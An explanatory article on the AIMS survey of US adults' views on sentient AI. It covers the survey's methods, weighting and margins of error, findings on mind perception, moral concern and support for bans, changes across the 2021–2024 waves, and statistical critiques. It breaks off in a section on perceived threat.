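# The AIMS Survey: Tracking What Americans Think About Sentient AI

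## What the AIMS survey is and how it produces its figures

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is a recurring poll of US adults about artificial intelligence, especially AI systems that could have feelings. Respondents say how much mind they see in today's systems, whether a sentient AI would deserve respect, protection or legal rights, and how much harm they expect from AI. Sentience Institute, a small American nonprofit, has run the survey since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) calls the design longitudinal, but each round, or "wave", surveys a new sample. The results can therefore show changes in the population's views, but not whether any individual changed their mind.

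Sentience Institute (2022), founded in 2017, describes itself as a think tank doing "longtermist" research, meaning research concerned with the far future. Its central theme is the expansion of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person thinks matter morally. Much of its early work dealt with farmed animals, but its focus has since moved to "digital minds", computer systems that appear to reason, feel or act on their own. Because the institute has a cause as well as a research programme, readers have good reason to want to check how it reaches its results. They can check most of this work, since the staff post the questionnaires, data and analysis code online.

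Polling on an issue usually starts once it is in the news, and the institute wanted figures from before then. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) lists five goals for the first wave. The first was to set a baseline for tracking later change. The next three were to compare concern for AI with concern for animals and the environment, to see which attitudes go together, and to see how attitudes vary with traits such as age and gender. The fifth was to test researchers' own predictions. If the public proved far more hostile to AI rights than the staff expected, for instance, the institute might put more resources into finding out why.

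The timing was useful because the first two main waves fell on either side of two prominent AI events. Data collection for the first wave ended by 31 December 2021. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed publicly that the company's LaMDA language model was sentient, and Google later fired him. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The second main wave began in April 2023. Because no wave fell between the two events, the survey cannot separate their effects.

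### The waves so far

The institute's end-of-year summaries show AIMS growing from a single publication into an ongoing project. In 2022, Sentience Institute counted the first report and its open data among its two most notable publications of the year, and asked donors for $90,000 for further work on digital minds, including surveys. Anthis (2024), in *2024 End of Year Summary*, wrote that the institute was then collecting responses for a new wave. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, lists three peer-reviewed papers based on the data and mentions that the institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025.

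A supplement is a one-time survey with largely different questions. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the first supplement, which focused on risk, regulation and large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT).

| Round | Dates | Respondents | Effective sample after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main survey 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 942 |
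| Main survey 2023 | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 1,109 |
| Supplement 2023 | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 1,082 |
| Main survey 2024, Ipsos sample | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 1,023 |
| Main survey 2024, Prolific sample | November–December 2024 | 1,510 | 1,269 |
| Main survey 2025 | 2025 | not given | not given |
| Supplement 2025 | 2025 | not given | not given |

(The figure of 1,099 really does occur twice, for two unrelated samples.)

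No results from the 2025 rounds appear to be public as of early December 2026. This is not very surprising, because *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reported on the 2024 wave only in February 2026, more than a year after the fieldwork. The institute's last annual summary came out in mid-January, so the one for 2026 may still be some weeks away.

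### What respondents read and answer

The survey first gives respondents a few definitions. "Robots/AIs" are "intelligent entities built by humans", with or without a physical body, now or in the future. They include robots, problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains. The researchers define sentience as being able to have good or bad experiences, for example to feel happy or to suffer.

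Most of the moral questions concern AIs that are assumed to be sentient, so a respondent can agree that such an AI deserves respect without thinking that ChatGPT does. Someone who thinks no machine could ever feel anything must either answer about a case they consider impossible or choose "no opinion". Pauketat and colleagues did not define other terms, such as "moral circle" and "welfare", in 2021, and they concede that some of the moral consideration they measured might reflect a misunderstanding of those words. In the 2023 supplement, the researchers dropped "sentient" from many of the same statements, so respondents judged the treatment of AIs in general. Figures from the supplement and the main survey can therefore look comparable even though they come from different questions.

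The main questionnaire has six sections. The first two, which appear in random order, cover the moral consideration of AIs and "social integration", which includes how threatening AIs seem and how connected to humans. The third covers forecasts, including some about an imagined future in which sentient AIs are common. The last three cover the moral consideration of animals and the environment, psychological tendencies (such as seeing human qualities in machines), and demographics. Within most sections, each respondent sees the items in a random order, so that no question always influences the answers to the same next one.

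Most items are statements with six answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral midpoint, plus a "no opinion" option. Questions about mental capacities use a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Respondents also say how much moral concern they should show for eleven kinds of AI, from cleaning robots to exact digital copies of human brains, and choose between pairs of circles to show how connected each kind is to humans. They answer some forecasting questions with a number of years, and a few other questions with "yes", "no" or "not sure".

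The survey includes an attention check to catch people who click without reading. In the 2023 supplement, the check looks like one more statement, a remark on the history of the word "robot", but ends with the instruction "If you read this, respond with 'Agree' for this item." That answer is a little unfortunate because some respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence bias, and anyone who ticks "agree" for every item passes the check.

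That matters because agreeing with nearly all the moral statements means expressing more concern for AI. In the 2021 report, Pauketat and colleagues raise both acquiescence and the worry that people give answers that sound decent. They are somewhat reassured that respondents also called AIs threatening and said that AIs should be subservient to humans. This is a fair reply to the worry about decent-sounding answers, but it does little to rule out acquiescence, since people who habitually agree would agree with those statements too.

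### Who answers, and how much each answer counts

Sentience Institute buys its standard sample from the polling company Ipsos, which draws on its own iSay panel and others such as Dynata and Disqo. Panel members are people who have signed up to take surveys online. Ipsos fills quotas for age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and income, so the sample resembles the adult population on those traits.

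In 2021 the quotas for some categories of income and education did not quite fill, so Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues extended recruitment, as they report in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) 2021* (2022). They then corrected the remaining imbalance by weighting, which counts some respondents more than others. Their method, raking, adjusts the weights for one trait at a time. It scales them until the age groups match the census, then does the same for gender, which slightly upsets the age balance, and repeats the cycle through all the traits until they all match. The first wave used census estimates for 2017, the second for 2021 and the third for 2023.

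Weighting has a price. If a few people stand in for many, the sample carries less information than its headcount suggests. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which for weights *w* and *n* respondents is usually approximated as *n*Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)². It equals 1 when everyone counts the same and rises as the weights become more uneven. In 2021 it was 1.308, so the 1,232 respondents were worth

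1,232 / 1.308 ≈ 942

equally weighted ones. For a result near 50%, the 95% margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 942) ≈ 0.032,

or about 3.2 percentage points either way. Without the correction it would be 2.8.

Later samples needed less weighting. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports a design effect of 1.05 for the second main wave, for a margin of error of about 2.9 points despite the smaller sample. The 2024 Ipsos sample had a design effect of 1.07 and a margin of about 3.1 points.

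All these margins assume that participants were selected at random, but they were volunteers from a panel. Quotas and weights balance the sample on six traits but cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how comfortable people who join online panels are with technology. In the 2024 wave, the Ipsos and Prolific samples differed on most items even after weighting, which shows how much recruitment can matter. A margin of 3.2 points is therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty.

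The researchers preregistered their plans for each wave on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, so that they could not quietly choose the analysis after seeing the answers. The 2021 plan dates from October of that year. They amended it in December to cover the extra sampling, and the amendment was approved in January 2022, just after data collection had ended. The regressions in the 2023 supplement, which relate attitudes to demographics, were not preregistered.

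The 2021 filing also included the staff's forecasts of the results, given as ranges that they expected to be right 80% of the time. Of the 77 results, 53 (69%) fell within the forecast range, 18 were above it, and 6 were below. The published comparison uses only the forecasts from the two of the four forecasters who had counted "somewhat agree" as agreement.

### From single items to indices

Many AIMS results are indices, which are averages of several related items. An index is usually steadier than a single question because one odd answer affects it less. The 2021 report has twelve indices. "Perceived Threat" averages responses to three statements: that robots/AIs may be harmful to the respondent personally, to people in the USA and to future generations. "AS Treatment" (AS stands for artificial sentience) averages responses to six items on whether sentient AIs deserve respect and a place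 in the moral circle, whether damaging, reprogramming or torturing them is wrong, and whether AI welfare is among the most important social issues in the world.

The names of some measures can mislead. "AS Caution" averages support for three global bans, but only one concerns sentient AI. The other two would stop the development of AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, so someone who dislikes brain implants but has no view on machine feelings could score fairly high. "Mind Perception" averages two questions about feeling and two about reasoning. Respondents answered the two pairs very differently, so the middling average doesn't represent their answers to either.

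To build an index from agreement items, the researchers convert each answer to a number and average the results. The three grades of disagreement become 1, 2 and 3, "no opinion" becomes 4, and the three grades of agreement become 5, 6 and 7. Suppose a respondent strongly agrees with the ban on sentient AI, agrees with the ban on enhanced humans and has no opinion on hybrids. The AS Caution score is (7 + 6 + 4) / 3, or about 5.7. Without the third item, the score would be 6.5.

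Pauketat and colleagues defend the choice in the 2021 report on two reasonable grounds: dropping people item by item would shrink the sample, and it could bias the estimates if those without an opinion differ from everyone else. But the choice treats "I don't know" and "I'm exactly in between" as the same answer, so many "I don't know" responses move an index towards 4 even though they don't reflect moderate views.

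### "No opinion" and the agreement rate

For single items, by contrast, AIMS excludes "no opinion" answers. The agreement rate, which most AIMS headlines use, is the percentage of the remaining respondents who chose "somewhat agree", "agree" or "strongly agree".

Take legal rights. In 2021, 37.2% agreed with granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs. That item belongs to a group of nine on policy and activism, for which "no opinion" averaged 18.29%. If the legal-rights item was typical of its group, about 82% of the sample had a view, and the share of all respondents in favour was

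0.372 × 0.817 ≈ 0.304,

or roughly 30%. Some 51% were against and 18% had no opinion. The item's own rate of "no opinion" may well differ from the average, and the open data would settle it, but the answer does not depend on it much: at 12% the share in favour would be about 33%, and at 25% about 28%. The margin of error widens a little too, to about 3.4 points on the 37.2%, because fewer people stand behind the figure.

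The size of the adjustment varies widely between questions. In 2021, between 15% and 18% of respondents had no opinion on most of the moral and policy items about AI, compared with about 11% for perceived threat, 5% for the environment and 4% for animals. An agreement rate for animals therefore covers nearly the whole sample, while one for sentient AI leaves out about a sixth of it.

Even the survey's own researchers seem to have switched between the two bases. Pauketat and colleagues' forum summary of the 2021 results gives 30.31% agreement that AI welfare is one of the most important social issues, while their full report gives "one-quarter of people". Both figures can be right, because about 17% of respondents had no opinion, and 30.31% of those who had one is about 25% of all respondents.

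AIMS calculates percentages differently for questions with a "not sure" option, counting unsure respondents in the total. In 2021, 34.82% said that sentient AI was possible, 23.65% said that it was not, and 41.53% were not sure. If AIMS had calculated this like an agreement rate, leaving out the unsure respondents, the figure for "possible" would have been 60%.

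## What respondents say about AI minds and moral concern for AI

In spring 2023, about one American adult in five believed that some existing AI was already sentient. When the researchers put the question directly, 18.8% of respondents said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure, according to Anthis and colleagues. Age made a large difference: 25.6% of adults aged 18 to 35 said yes, but only 10.7% of those aged 55 or over. (Unless another year appears, the figures in this section come from 2023, either from the main survey or from the supplement.)

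Fewer people believed this of ChatGPT, the best-known system. Pauketat and colleagues note that 10% of respondents in the supplement said it was sentient. Many of those who said yes to the general question were probably thinking of something other than ChatGPT, but nobody asked them what they had in mind.

### Thinking without feeling

On sliding scales from 0 to 100, respondents gave current AIs an average of 67.1 for thinking analytically and 53.8 for being rational, but only 36.8 for experiencing emotions and 36.5 for having feelings. The scores for emotions and feelings look high next to the 18.8%, but respondents disagreed widely, so the averages may describe rather few of them. The standard errors that Anthis and colleagues report imply that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 31 points, compared with about 29 for answers spread evenly over the whole scale.

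Respondents to the supplement gave large language models lower scores on all four capacities: 57.7 for analysis, 48.0 for rationality, 32.7 for emotions and 31.9 for feelings. This is somewhat surprising because language models had set off much of the public discussion about AI minds. The wording may be part of the reason, since "robots/AIs" lets people picture the most impressive machine they can think of, while the survey defines a language model in technical terms, as algorithms that summarize and generate text. The supplement also had a different sample and dealt mostly with risk, which may account for some of the gap.

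In the supplement, respondents also gave language models 51.4 for being friendly with humans, 44.1 for seeking power and 41.1 for self-awareness. Pauketat and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which identifies ratings that tend to rise and fall together, and found three groups: thinking and getting on with people, setting one's own goals, and feeling. Friendliness was grouped with rationality and analysis, not with emotion. People can apparently find a chatbot friendly without thinking it feels anything. The researchers worry that people might use this denial of feeling to exclude such systems from moral concern.

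### When "never" is an option

Asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38.2% of respondents to the main survey said yes, 38.0% were not sure and 23.8% said no. Another question, which began "If you had to guess", asked how many years it would take. Only 10.0% chose "never", while 20.0% said AI was already sentient and the remaining 70% or so gave a number of years.

The second question had no "not sure" option, so people without a firm view had to pick an answer. That can't fully explain the difference between the two sets of answers, because the share saying "never" also fell. At least 14% of respondents seem to have ruled out sentient AI in one answer but allowed for it in another when asked to guess.

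The survey's median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. This median treats "already" as zero years and excludes everyone who said "never". Among people who expected sentient AI in the future, the median was ten years. If the "never" answers were included, the overall median would be between five and ten years.

Some forecasts in the supplement seem even less considered. The median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years but "human-level AI" in five. Many researchers use the two terms to mean roughly the same thing, and the questionnaire didn't define either.

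### Which protections people support

The table lists ten statements in order of support, with agreement rates for sentient AIs and, from the supplement, for AIs in general.

| Statement | Sentient AIs (main survey) | All AIs (supplement) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 76.4% | 60.7% | 15.7 (11.6 to 19.9) |
| They deserve respect | 71.1% | 55.7% | 15.4 (11.1 to 19.7) |
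| Damaging them without their consent is wrong | 65.1% | 46.2% | 18.9 (14.5 to 23.3) |
| Supports welfare standards for them | 57.5% | 42.9% | 14.6 (10.2 to 19.0) |
| Supports campaigns against their exploitation | 55.8% | 53.0% | 2.8 (−1.8 to 7.3) |
| Supports calls to fund research that protects them | 52.0% | 41.8% | 9.8 (5.8 to 14.7) |
| Re-programming them without their consent is wrong | 45.2% | 29.7% | 15.5 (11.2 to 19.8) |
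| They belong in the moral circle | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 (4.0 to 12.7) |
| Supports legal rights for them | 37.7% | 26.8% | 10.9 (6.7 to 14.9) |
| Would consider joining a demonstration for them | 35.6% | 29.3% | 6.3 (2.1 to 10.5) |

Most people object to cruelty towards a sentient AI. Fewer support protections that would interfere with ordinary uses of the technology or require something of them personally. On other items in Anthis and colleagues, 65.2% of respondents supported safeguards on scientific research, but 47.9% supported a global ban on using sentient AIs for labor without their consent, and 39.4% supported a "bill of rights" for them.

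About 76% agreed with the statement against torturing AI, but only 45% agreed with the one on the moral circle. Yet anyone who thinks torturing an AI is wrong because of what it does to the AI already includes that AI in the moral circle. Perhaps some people oppose torture for other reasons, such as what it does to the torturer. A simpler explanation is that many respondents had never seen the phrase "moral circle", which the questionnaire didn't define. It is therefore risky to treat the 45% as the share of Americans who would give sentient AI any moral standing.

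### Which AIs matter, and compared with what

Respondents rated their moral concern for eleven kinds of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains scored highest (3.43), followed by human-like companion robots (3.34), human-like retail robots (3.11), animal-like companion robots (3.10), exact digital copies of animals (3.07) and AI personal assistants (3.02). Complex language algorithms (2.90), factory robots (2.78), cleaning robots (2.66), virtual avatars (2.63) and video game characters (2.46) scored below the midpoint of 3.

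The moral concern ranking spans less than one point, and Pauketat and colleagues found no significant difference between some adjacent entries, including the two kinds of animal-like AI. Still, respondents clearly showed more concern for AIs that resemble humans or animals. Feeling that an AI is connected to humans seems to be separate from moral concern for it. Brain copies and video game characters did not differ significantly in how connected to humans they felt, although they are at opposite ends of the concern ranking.

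The item about "complex language algorithms" doesn't suggest that they might feel anything. The supplement had three statements about what should follow if a large language model developed the capacity to suffer. Among respondents, 67.9% agreed that "we must ensure we don't cause unnecessary suffering", 56.9% that we must pay more attention to the models' welfare, and 50.4% that we must respect their personhood. All three statements assume the capacity to suffer, so the answers don't measure how likely respondents thought it was.

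Respondents showed much less moral concern for AI than for animals or the environment. In the 2023 main survey, the differences among these three accounted for about 25% of the variation in answers about who belongs in the moral circle. The differences among the eleven kinds of AI accounted for only about 5% of the variation in concern for them. AI also came last on whether its welfare is among the most important social issues today. That comparison is a little unfair, because animals are suffering now and most respondents did not believe that any AI could suffer. Someone who would care a great deal about a sentient AI could sensibly disagree that AI welfare was a pressing issue in 2023.

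Pauketat and colleagues report that in 2021, 80.06% of respondents agreed that robots/AIs should be subservient to humans. Of the survey's findings, this seems the hardest to reconcile with respondents' moral concern for AI. But the statement is about AIs in general, and most of those who agreed probably pictured a machine that feels nothing. Even someone picturing a sentient AI could hold both views, just as many people expect a dog to obey but would be appalled to see someone kick it.

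### Protecting sentient AI while banning it

In the main survey, 61.5% supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI. Since 71.1% thought that sentient AIs deserve respect, many people must hold both views. If the two percentages covered exactly the same respondents, the overlap would be at least

61.5 + 71.1 − 100 = 32.6%,

or about a third.

Respondents can consistently agree that sentient AIs should be treated with respect if they exist and also support a ban on creating them. Concern for AI can be a reason to support the ban. Pauketat and colleagues partly modeled their measure of caution on a 2021 proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called for a moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology" (roughly, artificial conscious experience). He worried that such systems might suffer, possibly in enormous numbers.

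Probably few respondents shared Metzinger's reasoning, however. The other two bans in the caution measure, on robot-human hybrids and AI-enhanced humans, were more popular, at 67.8% and 65.8%. In the supplement, 62.9% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans, and 64.4% supported banning the data centers large enough to train it. General wariness of advanced AI is a more natural explanation than sympathy for machines that might suffer, since between 60% and 70% supported banning each of five quite different technologies. It also fits the 2021 finding that caution had no correlation with moral concern for sentient AI. The survey didn't ask people for their reasons, though, so how many had each motive remains a guess.

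### What the forecasters expected

The ban result surprised forecasters on Metaculus, a website whose users estimate the chances of future events. In March 2022, *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) compared five results from 2021 with Metaculus forecasts. Between 30 and 47 people forecast each item, after the fieldwork but before the results were public, so their forecasts, unlike those of the institute's own staff, were not part of the preregistration.

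| Item (2021) | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Published result | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a ban on sentient AI | 24.4% | 13–38% | 57.7% | 48% |
| Supports legal rights for sentient AI | 14.8% | 8–25% | 37.2% | 32% |
| AI welfare is among the most important social issues | 3.7% | 1.5–7% | 30.3% | 27% |
| AI may harm future generations | 65.7% | 53–78% | 69.2% | 63% |
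| Sentient AI is possible | 38.6% | 27–51% | 34.8% | 35% |

The last column adds back the people with "no opinion", using the rates Pauketat gives for each item. This matters because Metaculus' *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed* (2022) asked for forecasts about all US adults, and some forecasters may not have realized that the published figure would leave out a sixth of those adults. With these people included, the forecasters slightly overestimated how threatening people find AI, rather than underestimating it, but their forecasts for the ban, legal rights and AI welfare were still far too low.

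The staff's own forecasts were more accurate. Of nine general statements about moral concern for AI in 2021, only two drew more agreement than the preregistered ranges predicted, although Anthis and colleagues describe the concern as surprisingly high. The first was that it is wrong to blackmail people by threatening robots or AIs they care about, and 87.6% agreed, against a predicted 53–80%. The victim of that blackmail is a person, so agreement is weak evidence of concern for AI. The second was that AI welfare is one of the most important social issues, and 30.3% agreed, against a predicted 7–20%. Scores for AI emotions and feelings also exceeded the predicted ranges.

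A forecast can miss because of how people answer surveys as well as what they believe. A Metaculus user who put AI welfare at 4% may have been right that hardly anyone would bring it up unprompted. But ticking "somewhat agree" is much easier than raising the subject, and on a scale with no neutral midpoint, even a slight leaning toward agreement counts as agreement.

### Does the word "sentient" raise concern?

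On average, the ten statements in the first table drew about 12 points more agreement when they concerned sentient AIs than when they concerned all AIs. The gap was largest for physical damage (18.9 points) and was too small to rule out chance only for campaigns against exploitation. Anthis and colleagues conclude that specifying sentience increases support for treating AI well.

That is plausible, but the questions around the statements changed along with the wording. The researchers compared two surveys conducted weeks apart, rather than randomly assigning people in one sample to see the statements with or without the word "sentient". Pauketat and colleagues explain that the main survey had a clear moral framing, while the supplement had a clear framing of risk and safety. Respondents to the supplement saw the moral statements only after a series of items on subjects such as human extinction,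 which could easily have made them less generous towards AI.

The question about banning sentient AI had the same wording in both surveys, so wording can't explain why support was 8 points higher in the supplement (69.5%) than in the main survey (61.5%). Support for the other two bans was also higher in the supplement, by 4.5 and 5.3 points. If the supplement's setting lowered moral concern by as much as it seems to have raised support for the ban on sentient AI, it could account for all of the gap on demonstrations, nearly all of the gap on the moral circle, and about half of the gaps on torture and respect.

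However, the surrounding questions seem to have made little difference on one moral item. The statement that AI welfare is among the most important social issues never contained the word "sentient", so its wording was also the same in both questionnaires. In the supplement, 29.8% agreed with it, compared with 30.3% in the 2021 main survey. Anthis and colleagues found no significant change on this item between the two main waves.

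Using the word probably raises concern, since gaps of 15 points or more are hard to explain by context alone. The size of its effect is much less certain than the table's confidence intervals suggest, because they account for chance differences between samples but not for differences between questionnaires. Randomly assigning respondents in a single survey to questions with or without the word would settle the matter at fairly little expense.

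### How far the wording produces the answers

One of several doubts the researchers raise about their results is that words such as "torture", "blackmail" and "respect" may prompt a stock response. The supplement gives some support for this. In it, 60.7% agreed that torturing robots/AIs is wrong, even though nothing in the statement implied that they could feel. The word "torture" itself suggests a victim, and agreement was 14 points lower for "physically damaging" them. Pauketat and colleagues are reassured that respondents agreed with harsher statements about threat and subservience, but this doesn't show that respondents would have objected as strongly to a blander description of the same act.

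Acquiescence bias is easier to measure. In the supplement, 71.0% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI development. If answers were perfectly consistent, 29.0% would have agreed with the reversed statement, that they opposed such regulation, but 36.7% did, so roughly 8% of respondents must have agreed with both. Averaging the two versions puts support at about 67%, still a large majority.

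The moral statements have no such reversed version. If acquiescence inflated agreement with them by the same 4 points, respect for sentient AI would fall to about 67%, and funding for protective research would lose its narrow majority. The effect could well be larger here, because people have had less time to form views on robot welfare than on government regulation. The ranking of the statements is more trustworthy than any single percentage, because someone who agrees with everything raises the figures for legal rights and torture equally, and these are still almost 40 points apart.

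The survey's subject may also influence the answers, because a long questionnaire about sentient AI implies that sentient AI is possible and worth taking seriously. Anthis and colleagues told participants that the research was not meant to promote any viewpoint, but they accept that a few AI questions inside a general survey might have produced quite different results. Pauketat and colleagues decided against hypothetical questions ("if an AI were sentient...") because people might understand the hypothetical differently from one year to the next. That is a good reason in a survey built to track change, but avoiding hypotheticals doesn't make the estimates for any single year more accurate.

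Some respondents who thought sentient AI was impossible still gave opinions on how to treat it, although they could have chosen "no opinion". In 2021, 23.65% of respondents thought sentient AI was impossible, but on average only about 17% chose "no opinion" on the statements about how to treat sentient AIs. Even if everyone who chose "no opinion" thought sentient AI was impossible, which is unlikely given how many people were unsure, that would leave about 7% of the sample who thought it was impossible and gave an opinion anyway.

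## What changed between 2021, 2023 and 2024

Loaded words and respondents' tendency to agree with statements can distort a single year's figures, but they matter less for comparisons between years because the main survey has asked almost the same questions each time. If the word "torture" adds 10 points to agreement in every wave, it doesn't affect the difference between waves.

Americans felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, and support for a ban on sentient AI rose by about 8 points between 2021 and 2024. Views on how people should treat sentient AIs hardly changed, and neither did the share who think sentient AI already exists.

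| Measure | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some existing AI is sentient | similar to 2023 | 18.8% | 17%* |
| Sentient AI is possible | 34.8% | 38.2% | 35%* |
| AIs think analytically (0–100) | 62.7 | 67.1 | – |
| AIs are rational (0–100) | 51.4 | 53.8 | – |
| AIs experience emotions (0–100) | 34.3 | 36.8 | – |
| AIs have feelings (0–100) | 33.7 | 36.5 | – |
| Average of these four ratings | 45.5 | 48.6 | 45.6* |
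| Average concern for eleven kinds of AI (1–5) | lower than in 2023 | 2.95 | 2.94* |
| AI may harm me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% | – |
| AI may harm people in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% | – |
| AI may harm future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% | – |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 74.9% | 71.1% | – |
| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle | 48.3% | 44.6% | – |
| Supports legal rights for sentient AIs | 37.2% | 37.7% | – |
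| Supports a ban on sentient AI | 57.7% | 61.5% | 66% |

(An asterisk marks an unweighted figure. The text of the 2024 report gives few results for single questions and leaves the rest to an interactive table, so several rows have no 2024 figure.)

In 2024, 17% of respondents said that sentient AI exists, compared with 18.8% in 2023. The 2023 figure is weighted to the census and the 2024 figure is not, but this probably makes only a small difference because the 2024 sample needed little weighting. Even if both figures were weighted, a gap of 1.8 points would be weak evidence of a change, because its standard error is about 1.6 points. Anthis and colleagues also found no significant change on this question between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT and its competitors were released during these years, with no visible effect on the answers.

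### Two accounts of the same data

In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues called public opinion "largely consistent" with 2021. They compared 93 items and indices and found nine significant changes, including increases in perceived threat, the belief that AIs think analytically, concern for animal-like companion robots, exposure to stories and news about AI, and the estimated chance of sentient AI within 100 years.

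The conference paper by Anthis and colleagues reports more change between the same two samples than the 2023 report does, with significant rises in all four mind ratings, all three threat items and concern for ten of the eleven kinds of AI. All three researchers who wrote the 2023 report also worked on the paper.

Part of the explanation is how strictly each publication corrected for multiple comparisons. With 93 tests and a cut-off of 0.05, chance alone would produce four or five "significant" results even if nobody's opinion had changed. Both publications therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results they call significant. The usual procedure ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with

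(*k* / *m*) × *q*,

where *q* is the rate of false alarms that the researchers will tolerate. If the 2023 report used the customary 5%, its ninth result needed a p-value below

(9 / 93) × 0.05 ≈ 0.005,

which is ten times stricter than the ordinary cut-off. Anthis and colleagues regressed the answers on time, used the ordinary cut-off of 0.05, and then checked the results with a tolerated rate of 10%. Every result passed except the rise in support for banning sentient AI.

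The looser threshold can't account for the whole difference, though. The ban's p-value was 0.046 before correction and 0.1005 after it. The usual procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by roughly the number of tests divided by its rank, which places the ban about 46% of the way down the ranking. Nearly half of the paper's tests must therefore have had p-values about as small as the ban's or smaller, while fewer than a tenth of the comparisons in the 2023 report were significant. Either the paper corrected for a much shorter list of tests, or its regressions gave smaller p-values for the same changes.

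The published averages suggest that the p-values are at least part of the answer. The rating for "experiencing emotions" rose from 34.3, with a standard error of 0.864, to 36.8, with a standard error of 0.919. Since the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.864² + 0.919²) ≈ 1.26,

so the rise of 2.5 points is about 2.0 standard errors. That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, which would require a rise of more than 4 points. The same calculation for all four ratings gives:

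| Rating | Rise, 2021–2023 | In standard errors | p-value implied | p-value in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 4.4 | 4.0 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Being rational | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Experiencing emotions | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| Having feelings | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Rounding can't explain these gaps. Oddly, the paper also reports very different p-values for emotions and rationality, though both rose by about the same number of standard errors. The regressions and the standard errors may have been calculated with different handling of the weights, or the paper may contain a mistake. Rerunning the open analysis code should show which.

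Of the four ratings, only "thinking analytically" showed a change that remained statistically significant after a strict correction. Pauketat and colleagues single out this rating in the 2023 report, which is the more cautious publication and seems to be right on this point.

### Did AI come to seem more feeling?

Answers to other questions in the survey provide little evidence that people saw more feeling in AI in 2023. Four questions from an established scale of anthropomorphism (seeing human qualities in things that aren't human) covered similar capacities, such as whether the average robot has consciousness or the average digital simulation has emotions. The average answers in 2023 ranged from 3.2 to 4.0 out of 10, and Anthis and colleagues found no significant change on any of the four questions.

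The researchers also weighted the two samples to different age targets. According to the paper's demographic table, adults 55 or over made up 45% of the target population in 2021 and 39% in 2023. The American public did not become that much younger in two years, so the difference must come from the population estimates. Older respondents were much less likely to say that some AI is already sentient, so the younger target alone would raise the overall share who said so by a little under one percentage point.

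The effect on the emotion rating could be similar. An effect of only half a point would leave a rise of about 1.6 standard errors, too little to rule out chance. Applying the same age target to both waves would be a simple way to check.

By late 2024 the average of the four mind ratings had fallen back to 45.6, about its 2021 level. Pauketat and colleagues report this figure without weights. Weighting would have to add 3 points to bring it up to the 2023 average, which seems unlikely because the sample already resembled the census fairly closely. The drop is roughly three standard errors, which makes it stronger evidence than the earlier rise in the emotion rating. Perhaps people were most impressed with AI in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but with only three waves this is a guess.

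### Which moral concern rose

Anthis and colleagues write in their abstract that moral concern for AI "significantly increased in 2023" and give two examples: 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights. These are poor examples of an increase, because agreement on respect fell almost 4 points from 75% in 2021, and support for legal rights rose by only half a point.

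The increase comes from a different set of questions, the ratings of moral concern for eleven kinds of AI. The average rating rose significantly, as did ten of the eleven individual ratings. The rating for video game characters stayed at 2.46.

The individual changes were small. Concern for exact digital copies of human brains rose from 3.33 to 3.43 on the five-point scale, or about 1.9 standard errors if the 2021 answers varied as much as those from 2023. Ten such rises are also much weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, because each respondent rated all eleven kinds. If the 2023 sample happened to include slightly more people who tend to give high ratings, most of the scores would have gone up together.

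Most of the statements about sentient AI moved the other way. The 2021 figures in the forum summary by Pauketat and colleagues allow a direct comparison:

- Agreement that sentient AIs belong in the moral circle fell from 48.3% to 44.6%.
- Agreement that it is wrong to damage them without their consent fell from 67.8% to 65.1%.
- Support for welfare standards fell from 59.0% to 57.5%.
- Agreement that they deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain fell from 81.6% to 77.2%.

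Anthis and colleagues found no significant change in the average answer to any of the moral statements. The average for the statement on respect, for instance, fell by about 1.8 standard errors. Averages fell on several statements at once, but this adds little evidence of a real change, for the same reason as with the eleven kinds of AI.

The ratings and the statements could really have moved in opposite directions, because they measure different things. The ratings cover named types of machine, whether or not those machines can feel, while the statements are about AIs that can feel by definition. After months of news about chatbots, a person might rate an AI assistant slightly higher without changing their mind about what a sentient being deserves. Whatever the reason for the higher ratings, they seem to have lasted, since the average was 2.95 in 2023 and 2.94 in 2024.

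### Threat and the ban on sentient AI

Both publications report a significant increase in perceived threat between 2021 and 2023. The share of respondents who agreed that AI may harm them personally rose by 8.0 points, and the other two threat items rose by 5.9 and 5.5 points. These increases are about 2.6 to 3.4 standard errors.

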